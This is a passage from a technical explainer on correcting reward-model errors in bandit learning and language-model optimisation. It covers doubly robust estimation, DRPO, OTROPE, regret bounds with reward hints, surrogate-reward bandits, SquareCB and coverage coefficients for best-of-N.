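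The formula also shows when using the reward model increases the variance. If an answer is worth 0.2 and the model scores it at 0.9, the model's error is larger than the answer's value. At the same 30 per cent, the doubly robust estimate for this answer has a variance of 1.68, against 0.63 for the inverse-probability estimate. Optimisation favours badly overrated answers, so this case matters out of proportion to its frequency.

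A learner can also run Hedge on doubly robust estimates instead of raw scores. These estimates are right on average, so the $2\varepsilon T$ term that reward-model error added to the regret bound disappears, and the error affects only their variance. For this to work, the learner must keep giving every answer some chance of being sent. A desk that always sends the top-scoring answer collects no labels for the others, so their scores stay uncorrected.

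### What the correction depends on

The estimate is called doubly robust because it tolerates a mistake in either of its two ingredients. Let $\hat p$ be the recorded probability and $p$ the real one. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average of

$$\Delta\cdot\Big(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\Big),$$

which is zero if either the score or the recorded probability is right. If the log gives 40 per cent for the answer that the desk really sends 30 per cent of the time, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.60 instead of 0.50. The inverse-probability estimate averages 0.375, and the direct method stays at 0.90. When both ingredients are somewhat wrong, their errors multiply, so two errors of moderate size can leave a small bias.

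The analysis also assumes that the developers did not train the reward model on the labels that now correct it. A model that had memorised those labels would have zero residuals on them, so the correction would be zero however wrong the model was elsewhere. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the policy under evaluation must not depend on those labels either. The reward model and the policy may share training data, so developers can optimise a policy against the reward model as usual and then evaluate it with fresh labels.

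### Tests on data with known answers

Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimates on nine public classification datasets, where the right label for every item is known. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset, fitted a linear model to the same half to supply the scores, and estimated the classifier's error rate on the other half. For each test item, they picked one label at random and revealed only whether it was right. They repeated this random selection 500 times and computed the root mean squared error of each estimate. Four of the datasets show the range of results.

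| Dataset | Items | Labels | Direct method | Inverse probability | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 6 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 336 | 8 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 26 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 10 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The doubly robust estimate had the smallest error on seven datasets, tied with inverse probability on one, and was slightly worse on Pendigits, so the abstract's claim that it "uniformly improves" on earlier methods is a little too strong. On the two smallest datasets, the biased direct method beat the unbiased inverse-probability estimate, because a few hundred items were not enough to average out the noise.

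The gains were larger when they used the estimates for learning. They filled in the missing losses for every label, which turns bandit data into something like full-information data, and trained new classifiers on the result. On Optdigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, the error rate was 64 per cent with inverse-probability estimates and 9 per cent with doubly robust ones. On another dataset the rates were much closer, at 8.9 and 8.3 per cent. They left out the direct method because it had done badly at evaluation, so the experiment does not show how a learner trained on raw scores would have fared. In a separate test on visits to a web portal, doubly robust estimates had 13.6 per cent less error on average than inverse-probability ones.

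*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) extended the theory to policies that randomise and added a test on a search engine's log. The engine had chosen whether to put a web link, a news item or a film first on the page. The reward was 1 if the user clicked on that result, −1 if the user clicked on one further down and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared each method's estimate with the known average reward of the policy that had produced the log. With that average scaled to 1, the direct method gave 1.213, inverse probability 0.995 and doubly robust 0.974.

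The direct method's estimates varied least across ten subsets of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.010, against about 0.04 for the other two methods. Judging the methods by consistency would therefore have favoured the direct method, even though its estimate was 21 per cent too high. The doubly robust estimate had a smaller error, which the researchers attributed to imperfect records of the engine's probabilities.

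### Why long texts are harder to correct

None of these tests had more than 26 options, whereas a language model can produce more texts than anyone could list and rarely writes the same long answer twice.

Suppose the base policy writes an answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 0.9. A log of 1,000 answers will probably not contain it, so its doubly robust estimate will still be 0.9. If the log does contain the answer and it fails, the estimate for that round is about −9,000. If the base policy never writes the answer, more logging can't correct the score. Dudík and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the logging policy has some chance of producing every output the new policy might choose.

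Correction with true labels tends to lower the estimates of overrated answers that are in the log, but overrated answers missing from the log keep their high estimates. A learner that picks the answer with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick answers that nobody has checked.

Estimating the average value of a policy is easier than estimating the value of each output, because only the ratio $\pi/p$ matters, and it can be moderate even when both probabilities are tiny. But a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the base policy chooses between two words with equal probability, while the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio at each position is 1.2 or 0.8. A typical output from the base policy has a ratio of 0.13, but the average is 1 because a few outputs have very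 large ratios. Even if every output is worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them all correctly, estimating the new policy's value from the log takes about 50 times as many labels as estimating it equally accurately from fresh samples of that policy. With 500 positions, the typical ratio is 0.00004 and the log requires about 300 million times as many labels.

Jiang and Li describe the same exponential growth in sequences of decisions. They reduce it by applying the doubly robust correction at every step, with a model that predicts the final reward from each intermediate point. For text, that would require a reward model that can score unfinished answers. Even with a perfect reward model, the randomness of the final label would remain, multiplied by the ratio for the whole text.

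Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that when the two policies overlap too little, the labels usually correct the estimate too little and occasionally far too much. Suppose that in 99 logs out of 100 the labelled outputs have an average ratio of at most 0.1. In those logs the residuals get at most a tenth of the weight they should have, and the estimate is nearly the direct method's. Because the ratios must average 1 over all possible logs, they average at least 90 in the hundredth log, and the correction is far too large. A developer with only one log will usually see a stable, plausible number that the labels have barely corrected.

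Leaving out the ratio avoids the instability but brings back the bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Xiang and colleagues use as a baseline, adds the unweighted average residual of the labelled outputs to the average score of the new policy's outputs. This works if the reward model has the same average error on both sets. In the earlier example with 1,000 Gaussian candidates, the model's error averaged zero over ordinary outputs and 2.3 for the winner, so labels on ordinary outputs would give a correction of zero and leave the error of 2.3 in place.

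### Training language models with the correction

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that standard reinforcement learning against a reward model is a form of the direct method, because the training objective contains the reward model's scores but no residuals. They added the residual term and trained Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on texts that readers had rated numerically.

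One experiment used a score model fitted to ratings with the sign reversed, so that it gave the worst texts the highest scores. Training on its scores alone gave significantly worse results, as judged by GPT-4, than training on scores from a sound model. Doubly robust training, which still used the correct ratings for its residuals, showed no such decline. But when the score model was fitted to the correct ratings from the same dataset, inverse-probability training without a score model did better than doubly robust training. The ratings were hard to predict, so the scores may have added more noise than information.

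Lin and colleagues needed a numerical rating for each text, whereas most preference data consist of comparisons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapted the method to comparisons and called the result doubly robust preference optimisation, or DRPO. Each training example has a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the base policy, and a label $z$ that is 1 if a person preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. A preference model $g(x,y,y')$ predicts the probability that $y$ beats $y'$. It can be a Bradley-Terry reward model or something more general. The aim is to raise the probability that the new policy's answer beats the base policy's, and each example contributes this estimate of it:

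$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[g(x,y,y_a)\big]}_{\text{direct method}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\tfrac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\Big]\big(z-g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Here $\hat\pi_0$ is the developers' estimate of the base policy, which may be uncertain if the answers came from someone else's model. Suppose the preference model gives $y_1$ an 80 per cent chance of winning, but the labeller prefers $y_2$. The residual is −0.8, so the correction lowers the estimate for policies that favour $y_1$ and raises it for those that favour $y_2$.

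As the number of comparisons grows, the estimate converges to the right value if either the preference model or $\hat\pi_0$ is correct. Convergence also requires coverage, meaning that the ratios between the new policy and the base policy stay below a fixed limit. The bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best available policy contains the product of the errors in the preference model and in $\hat\pi_0$. The corresponding bound for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, contains the reward model's error by itself, while the bound for DPO, which trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, contains the error in $\hat\pi_0$ by itself.

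Xu and colleagues checked the estimate on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier playing the part of human judgement so that they knew the right answer. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and spoiled $\hat\pi_0$ by using a model from before fine-tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the mean squared errors were:

| Comparisons | Both right | Wrong preference model | Wrong base policy | Both wrong |
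|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0249 | 0.0669 | 0.2652 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0188 | 0.0214 | 0.0693 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0084 | 0.0460 |

One correct ingredient clearly helps, but with a wrong preference model the error hardly falls after 1,000 comparisons. At 3,000, probabilities are still typically off by 0.13, though in theory the error should go to zero. This is probably because the researchers capped the ratios at 100 to control the variance, and the cap removes part of the correction.

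In training, they limited the ratios to a far narrower range, 0.04 to 2.5. If the new policy has made an answer 50 times as likely, the correction counts it as only 2.5 times as likely. The correction therefore removes the smallest share of the preference model's errors on the answers that training has promoted most. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially.

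The trained models still did well. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a GPT-4o-based judge, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry model won 57.5 to 98.5 per cent of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On a dialogue dataset, it beat PPO 57 per cent of the time. The PPO result is better evidence about the correction, because both methods used the same reward model. But the lead is modest, the models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge was another language model.

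### Corrections without text probabilities

Some methods don't need the probability of a text. If a service assigns each request at random to one of four language models, with equal chances, the probability of each choice is a quarter, however long the answer. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) uses this kind of random assignment to make doubly robust estimates of language models' value. It splits the data into parts and, in each part, corrects the scores of a reward model trained on the other parts, so that no label is used to correct a model it helped train. Such a log can be used to rank the models it includes, but it has no labels for a policy that nobody has yet deployed.

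The ratio is also known for best-of-$N$. An output that scores higher than a share $u$ of the base policy's outputs is $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely to be the winner as to be a single random draw. This ratio never exceeds $N$, so the correction cannot grow without bound as it does for long texts, but it can still waste most of the labels. With $N=1{,}000$, labels on 10,000 random outputs carry about as much information as labels on 20 winners.

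Xiang and colleagues propose OTROPE, which replaces probability ratios with similarity of meaning. It converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It weights the labelled outputs so that together they resemble the new policy's outputs as closely as possible. Apart from a smoothing step, this amounts to correcting each new output's score with the residual of its nearest labelled neighbour. The weights add up to 1, so no single label can produce a correction of −9,000.

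They tested OTROPE on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, by estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models. The scores came from a majority vote of small language models, and the labels came from answers by models other than GPT-4. OTROPE's average error was 0.029, compared with 0.130 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.124 for prediction-powered inference. OTROPE also had the lowest average error on a second benchmark, but its error varied much more between runs than the other methods' errors did. The doubly robust estimate was at a disadvantage because the token probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the ratios.

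OTROPE needs labelled outputs close to those of the new policy, and it assumes that the reward model makes similar errors on similar texts. This assumption can fail on technical answers. Two replies to a customer may differ in a single command-line option and have almost the same embedding, although one repairs the program and the other erases the customer's settings. If the reward model scores both at 0.9 and the log has a label only for the harmless reply, the correction will leave the destructive reply's score high.

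## Working out how much regret an accurate reward model can save

A support desk that gets a true label for every answer it sends could ignore the reward model and run a bandit algorithm such as EXP3, whose regret grows only like $\sqrt T$. The reward model is still worth using if it lowers that regret. The size of the possible reduction depends heavily on whether customers all ask the same question.

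### Rates for a given accuracy

Wei, Luo and Agarwal (2020), in *Taking a hint*, study a learner that gets a prediction of every output's reward before it chooses, and afterwards sees the true reward of the chosen output only. A reward model can supply the predictions. They measure its accuracy by its total squared error,

$$E=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_y\big(s_t(y)-r_t(y)\big)^2,$$

which counts only the worst-scored output in each round. A model whose largest error is 0.01 in each of a million rounds has $E=100$.

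If every customer asks the same question, regret need only grow like $\sqrt E$. Wei and Luo had shown this in 2018, with an algorithm that does not need to know $E$. If the questions differ and the comparator is the best of a fixed set of policies, the best achievable rate is

$$\min\{\sqrt T,\ \sqrt E\,T^{1/4}\},$$

and reaching it requires knowing $E$. For a learner that does not know $E$, Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match this rate for every value of $E$ at once. Their fallback has regret of order $\sqrt E\,T^{1/3}$.

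The table gives these rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of outputs and policies. Without a reward model, the rate would be 1,000.

| Largest error in each round | $E$ | Same question | Different questions, $E$ known | Different questions, $E$ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.032 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
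| 0.05 | 2,500 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

With an error of 0.05, $\sqrt E\,T^{1/4}$ would be 1,581, so a learner that knows $E$ does better by ignoring the model. In general, the model helps only if $E$ is below $\sqrt T$, which means a typical error below $T^{-1/4}$. A steady error of 0.05 meets this condition only for the first 160,000 rounds. If the learner doesn't know $E$, the model stops helping after 8,000 rounds.

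These are worst-case rates, so a particular desk may save more. They also compare well with the loss of up to 100,000 that a learner without true labels could incur with an error of 0.05.

### Testing only the plausible answers

Bandit feedback makes underrating a good answer more damaging than overrating a bad one. The learner sends an overrated answer, sees the true reward and corrects the estimate, but it rarely sends an underrated answer and may never discover the error. Sending random answers now and then can reveal these errors, but most random answers are bad, and each one can mean failing a problem the learner would otherwise have solved.

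Wei and colleagues reduce that cost with a technique they call action remapping. They add it to EXP4, a version of EXP3 that keeps weights on policies instead of outputs. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner finds the highest score and makes a shortlist of the answers that score within a margin $\tau$ of it.
2. If a policy recommends an answer that is not on the shortlist, the learner treats it as recommending the top-scoring answer.
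3. For this round only, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the score of the answer that the policy now recommends.
4. With probability $1-\mu$, it draws a policy according to these weights and sends that policy's answer. Otherwise it tests a random answer from the shortlist.
5. It uses the true reward to form the doubly robust estimate for each shortlisted answer, and updates the policies' permanent weights with those estimates.

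Suppose the margin is 0.1 and three answers score 0.80, 0.74 and 0.40. The learner will test the first two but not the third, and will treat a policy that recommends the third as if it recommended the first.

Let $e$ be the model's largest error in the round. Any two shortlisted answers have scores within $\tau$ of each other, so their true rewards differ by at most $\tau+2e$, and a test adds at most that much regret. Leaving an answer off the shortlist can also add regret, because that answer may have been the best one. Its score was more than $\tau$ below the top, so it can beat the top-scoring answer only if the model's errors on the two answers add up to more than $\tau$. The loss is then at most $2e-\tau$, which is never more than $e^2/\tau$. Summed over all rounds, remapping adds at most $E/\tau$ to the regret.

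With $K$ answers and $N$ policies, the full bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta K^2E}{\mu}+\mu T\tau+2\mu\sqrt{ET}+\frac{E}{\tau}.$$

The first two terms are the regret from learning which policy is best, the next two come from the tests, and the last comes from remapping. A wider margin increases the regret from tests but excludes fewer good answers. Without remapping, Wei and colleagues get a rate of $(ET)^{1/3}$ from random tests, which is 464 for the model with $E=100$. Remapping lowers it to 316.

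The constants in the bound reduce the saving considerably. With 10 answers, 100 policies, a million rounds and $E=100$, the recommended settings test about 4.6 per cent of customers, use a margin of 0.047 and give a regret bound of about 8,200. EXP4 without a reward model has a bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$, or about 9,600. A reward model that is never off by more than 0.01 therefore lowers the regret bound by only about a seventh.

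### Why different questions make it harder

The proof of the lower bound uses a reward model that may be wrong about one answer to one of many questions. Suppose customers ask 500 different questions, 2,000 times each, and every question has four possible answers. For each question, the model scores answer A at 0.50 and the other three at 0.39. In one possible world, all these scores are right. There are also 1,500 other worlds, one for each low-scoring answer, in which that answer is really worth 0.61 and all the other scores are right. The model's error on that answer is 0.22, which, squared and summed over the 2,000 customers who ask the question, gives an $E$ of about 97.

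The learner can tell these worlds apart only by trying the answer on a customer who asks the relevant question. Rewards in this example have no noise, so one test per combination is enough. But there are 1,500 combinations, and if the scores are right, each test loses 0.11 in reward, or 165 for all of them. If the learner skips the combination that matters, it loses 0.11 on each of 2,000 customers, or 220. It therefore risks a substantial loss whether or not it tests, even though the reward model is almost entirely correct.

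If there were only one question, the learner could find the error with three tests, for a total regret of 0.33. With full-information feedback, it would see the error the first time the question came up, without having to send a doubtful answer. The problem is hard because the learner must find errors separately for each question and can find them only by testing.

### When nobody knows how accurate the model is

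A learner that is given $E$ can work out how much testing is worthwhile, but one that isn't may test too little. Wei and colleagues show that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ whenever the scores are perfect, then its regret grows faster than $\sqrt T$ in some other environment, even though $E$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ there.

The same support desk shows why. Suppose the learner makes only 15 tests on average in a million rounds, as long as the scores look perfect. Divide the 500 questions into 10 groups of 50. With three low-scoring answers per question, there are 30 combinations of a group and an answer, so at least one combination gets no more than half a test on average. The learner therefore has at least a 50% chance of never testing that combination.

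Now suppose the model scores that answer at 0.45 throughout the group, when it is really worth 0.55 and answer A is worth 0.50. The group has 100,000 customers, so $E$ is 1,000. A learner that never tests the answer loses 0.05 on each customer, or 5,000 in total. A learner that ignored the reward model would have regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, which is 2,000 here.

The fallback algorithm for unknown $E$ does not use remapping, because a badly wrong model could keep the good answers off the shortlist and the learner could not detect it. Instead, the algorithm tests all the answers and adjusts its learning rate to the residuals it observes. At worst, when $E$ is as large as $T$, its regret grows like $T^{5/6}$, or 100,000 for a million rounds. The better rate requires a trustworthy upper limit on $E$ from another source.

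EXP4 needs a weight for every policy, which is impractical if the policies are neural networks. Wei and colleagues get the same rates from a simpler method when customers arrive at random from a fixed population. The learner usually follows the policy that looks best on past data and occasionally tests a shortlisted answer. Choosing that policy requires a standard training procedure and an average that limits the influence of extreme estimates. If $E$ is unknown, the learner spends roughly the first $T^{1/3}$ rounds on random answers and uses the results to make a deliberately low estimate of $E$.

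If one of $M$ reward models is accurate, regret over $T$ rounds must still grow at least in proportion to $M$, for $M$ up to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, 1,000 reward models can be useless even if one of them is perfect, because finding it takes too many tests. When the same question repeats every round, regret grows only logarithmically in $M$.

### Noise in the labels counts as error

$E$ compares scores with the rewards that customers report, which are partly random. Suppose an answer fixes the problem for 70 per cent of customers, and the desk cannot tell in advance which ones. The best possible score is 0.7. It is off by 0.3 when the answer works and by 0.7 when it fails, so the average squared error is 0.21. Over a million rounds $E$ is at least 210,000, far above the limit of 1,000. Judged by $E$, even a reward model that predicts every success rate exactly saves no regret in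 the worst case.

To keep $E$ below 1,000, every candidate would have to work almost always or almost never, with at most about one exception in 1,000 customers. This applies even to poor candidates that no sensible policy would send, because $E$ uses the largest error in each round. The theory therefore fits tasks where the output fully determines the reward, such as writing a program that must pass a given set of tests. A reward model may still help on noisy tasks, but showing this would require a different kind of analysis.

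### Using a biased score to reduce noise

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides such an analysis for a simpler problem. The learner chooses among a few options, each with a fixed average reward, and wants to find the best one. The reward model's scores help if they rise and fall with the true reward from one customer to the next, no matter how large their errors are and even if they rank the options in reverse.

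Suppose the desk has sent one answer to 100 customers and it worked for 62 of them. The reward model, which can see each customer's error log, gave the answer an average score of 0.80 for these customers. For 10,000 other customers, who never received it, its average score is 0.74. The 100 customers apparently had easier problems than most, so 0.62 is probably too high. Ji and colleagues use the estimate

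$$\hat\mu=\bar r_n-\lambda\,(\bar s_n-\bar s_N),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N}{n+N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

where $\bar r_n$ and $\bar s_n$ are the average true reward and average score of the $n$ customers who got the answer, and $\bar s_N$ is the average score for the $N$ others. If the true reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of score, $\lambda$ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 0.59.

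The formula uses only the difference between two average scores, so a constant bias cancels. If the model added 0.2 to every score, the estimate would still be 0.59. With many unlabelled customers, the estimate's variance falls from $\sigma^2/n$ to about $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true reward and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and reward. If the scores are unrelated to the rewards, $\lambda$ tends to zero and the estimate approaches the ordinary average.

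The method needs both the score and the true reward for the same customers, because without both the learner cannot estimate $\lambda$ or tell whether its labelled customers were unusual. The unlabelled customers must also come from the same population as the labelled ones. If they came from an earlier month when problems were easier, and their average score were 0.78 instead of 0.74, the estimate would wrongly rise to 0.61.

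The correlation $\rho$ is measured across customers who receive the same answer, not across different answers. A reward model could rank all 1,000 stock answers perfectly and still have a $\rho$ of zero if it gave each answer the same score for every customer. Noise also limits the gain. If an answer works for 90 per cent of one half of the customers and 30 per cent of the other half, a model that predicts both rates exactly has a $\rho^2$ of only 0.375.

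The algorithm, MLA-UCB, tries each option four times. After that it always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. Options with few labels have wide margins, so the learner keeps returning to them until it is fairly sure that they are worse. More accurate estimates let it give up on bad options sooner. If true rewards and scores are jointly Gaussian, and the number of unlabelled scores for each inferior option grows at least like $(\ln T)^{4/3}$, the regret bound is

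$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sum_k\frac{2\Delta_k\ln T}{\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\Delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2(1-\rho_k^2)}\Big)}+O\big((\ln T)^{5/6}\big).$$

The sum runs over the inferior options, and $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the average reward of option $k$ and that of the best option. If the gap is 0.1, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are a million rounds, each inferior option contributes about 70 to the main term without a reward model, 36 when $\rho^2$ is 0.5 and 8 when it is 0.9. Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm with consistently low regret can improve on this main term in the long run.

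In one simulation, the best of five options had the lowest average score, so a learner that trusted the scores would have picked a worse option every time. MLA-UCB still had lower regret than the standard algorithm without scores, and its regret fell roughly linearly as $\rho^2$ rose. About 1,000 unlabelled scores per option gave nearly the full benefit.

They also tested the method on choosing among three older commercial language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 exam and textbook questions. In each round the learner sent a batch of questions to one model and saw what share it got right. The score was the share of the same batch that Llama 3.1 70B got right. Llama 3.1 70B is an open model that the user can run without paying for each query.

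This score is the same whichever commercial model the learner picks, so the learner cannot use it to find the best one, but it measures how hard the batch was. The average $\rho^2$ was 0.1457, and over 1,000 repetitions regret fell roughly in proportion, which implies a saving of about 15 per cent. In a second test, on recommending videos, $\rho^2$ was 0.0726 and the saving was again proportional.

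Rewards at a support desk are 0 or 1, not Gaussian. Ji and colleagues have a version of the method for other distributions, in which each choice applies to a whole batch of customers, but its guarantee requires batches of at least $8(\ln T)^4$. For $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, that is more than 18,000 customers per batch. The method worked in their simulations with batches of 100, so the requirement may be far stricter than necessary. They leave the harder case, where the best option depends on the question, to future work.

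### Training the reward model along the way

Both methods so far use the reward model's scores as given. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, instead keep training the model on each true label as it arrives. Their algorithm, SquareCB, handles different questions and works with any regression method that predicts rewards well. In each round it finds the top-scoring answer and gives each of the $K-1$ others the probability

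$$\frac{1}{K+\gamma\cdot\text{gap}},$$

where the gap is how far the answer's score lies below the top. The top-scoring answer gets the remaining probability. A larger $\gamma$ means less testing.

Suppose the regression method chooses among a class of functions, and the best of them is within $\varepsilon$ of the average true reward for every question and answer. Foster and Rakhlin prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le 2\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}+5\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T.$$

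Here $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is the amount by which the regression method's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class. Random noise in the labels raises both totals about equally, so it largely cancels here, unlike in $E$. With a class of 1,000 functions, this excess can be kept below about 14, however long the learner runs.

The last term is the regret that this algorithm's bound allows for misspecification. With 10 answers, a million rounds and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it comes to about 158,000, while the first term is only 23,500. A learner that used a fixed model with an error of 0.01 and no labels could lose at most about 20,000 to the model's errors. But that learner starts with an accurate model, whereas SquareCB starts with only a class of models that contains an accurate one, and has to find it.

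The factor $\sqrt K$ comes from the cost of testing. In each round, SquareCB's expected regret is at most about

$$\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\times(\text{expected squared error on the answer it sends}).$$

If the squared error could fall to zero, the learner could keep raising $\gamma$ and make both terms small. If the error stays near $\varepsilon^2$, the two terms still add up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2K}$ per round at the best choice of $\gamma$. With Foster and Rakhlin's settings for 10 answers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\gamma$ never exceeds about 447. An answer that scores 0.1 below the top then goes to nearly 2 per cent of customers for as long as the desk runs.

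For linear models with $d$ features and many answers, the corresponding factor is $\sqrt d$. SquareCB does better when there are few answers. With 4 answers and 25 features, its factor is 2 instead of 5, ignoring constants.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* replaces the worst-case $\varepsilon$ with a root-mean-square average over the questions customers ask. If the best function is exact on 99 per cent of questions and off by 0.5 on the rest, the worst-case error is 0.5 but the average is 0.05. The paper also removes the need to know $\varepsilon$ by running about $\ln T$ copies of the algorithm, or 13 for a million rounds, each tuned to a different error. A bandit algorithm learns which copy to follow. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns regret below $\sqrt T$, because SquareCB's bound already contains a term of at least that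 order and the search for the best copy adds little to the bound.

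## Measuring the error on the outputs that will be chosen

To use any of these bounds, developers need to estimate the reward model's error. They usually do this by sampling outputs from the base policy, collecting true labels for them and comparing the labels with the reward model's scores. This gives the error on typical outputs rather than on the ones that optimisation selects.

### Three measures of error

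For a single prompt, let $e(y)=s(y)-r(y)$ again be the model's error on output $y$.

The worst-case error is the largest $|e(y)|$ over all outputs. The bound of $2\varepsilon T$ used it because it limits the regret of every policy, but no sample can establish it. If 1,000 outputs sampled from the base policy all have errors below 0.05, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that errors of 0.05 or more occur in less than 0.3 per cent of its outputs, but those errors could be arbitrarily large.

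The mean squared error under the base policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e(y)^2\big].$$

Developers can estimate the reward model's squared error on these outputs from a sample, as long as they don't count noise in the labels as error. To separate the two, they can collect labels $r_1$ and $r_2$ for each output from different customers. If $s$ is the reward model's score, $(s-r_1)(s-r_2)$ equals the squared error on average, because the noise in one label is independent of the noise in the other.

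Pairwise disagreement is how often the scores and the true rewards rank two random outputs of the base policy differently, counting a pair as half a disagreement when only the scores or only the true rewards are tied. It is the easiest measure to estimate, since a labeller only has to say which output is better. Most reward-model benchmarks report its complement, accuracy, which is the share of comparisons the model gets right.

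The regret argument depends on the average error on the learner's outputs and on the comparator's. The two measures that developers can estimate describe only the base policy, so they are useful only if there is some limit on how far the learner and the comparator are from that policy.

### From typical outputs to chosen ones

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use two such limits. The average coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

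$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

and the uniform coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}_{\infty}$ is the largest value of the same ratio over all outputs. Both equal 1 for the base policy itself. The uniform coefficient is never the smaller of the two and is often far larger. For the earlier policy that chose between two words at each of 100 positions, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal ones, the average coefficient is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50. The uniform one is $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, because of a single text that takes the favoured word every time.

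The average coefficient is enough to carry the mean squared error over to the new policy. Write $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. The average size of the error under $\pi$ is then an average under $\pi_0$ with weights $w$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits it in two:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^2]}=\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}.$$

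The last step holds because $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]=\mathbb E_{\pi}[w]=C^{\pi}$. The resulting error bound replaces the worst-case error in the regret bound. If $\pi^*$ is the comparator, the true regret per round is at most the surrogate regret per round plus $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}+\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$.

With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the policy with 100 positions has an average error of at most 0.07. With 500 positions, the coverage coefficient is about 300 million and the bound on the average error is about 180, which is uninformative because errors cannot exceed 1.

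The inequality can hold with equality. Suppose the reward model has an error of 1 on a group of outputs that the base policy produces with a total probability of 0.0001, and no error elsewhere. The mean squared error under the base policy is 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error is 0.01. A policy that produces only outputs from that group has a coverage coefficient of 10,000 and an average error of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.0001}=1$. A test on 1,000 random outputs from the base policy would miss the whole group about 90 per cent of the time. If the group also has the highest scores, best-of-10,000 will return one of its members for about 63 per cent of prompts.

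For best-of-$N$, the coverage coefficient is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's average error is therefore at most about 22 times the root-mean-square error. In the earlier Gaussian example, the ratio was only 2.3. The bound is much higher because it covers the case where all the error is on the top-scoring outputs, and the mean squared error doesn't measure where the errors are.

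Developers can measure this error by labelling the outputs that the learner chooses. If rewards are 0 or 1, labelling 400 of these outputs is enough to estimate how much the reward model overrates them on average, to within about 0.05. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that comparing average rewards misses discrepancies among the highest-scoring outputs. It compares the reward model's whole distribution of scores with that of a gold reward model, on 2,000 held-out prompts, after every 300 training steps.

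Labels on the learner's choices don't help with the other error term, which is how much the reward model underrates the comparator. The comparator is the best policy, and nobody knows which outputs it would have chosen, so nobody can label them.

### Why coverage is unavoidable

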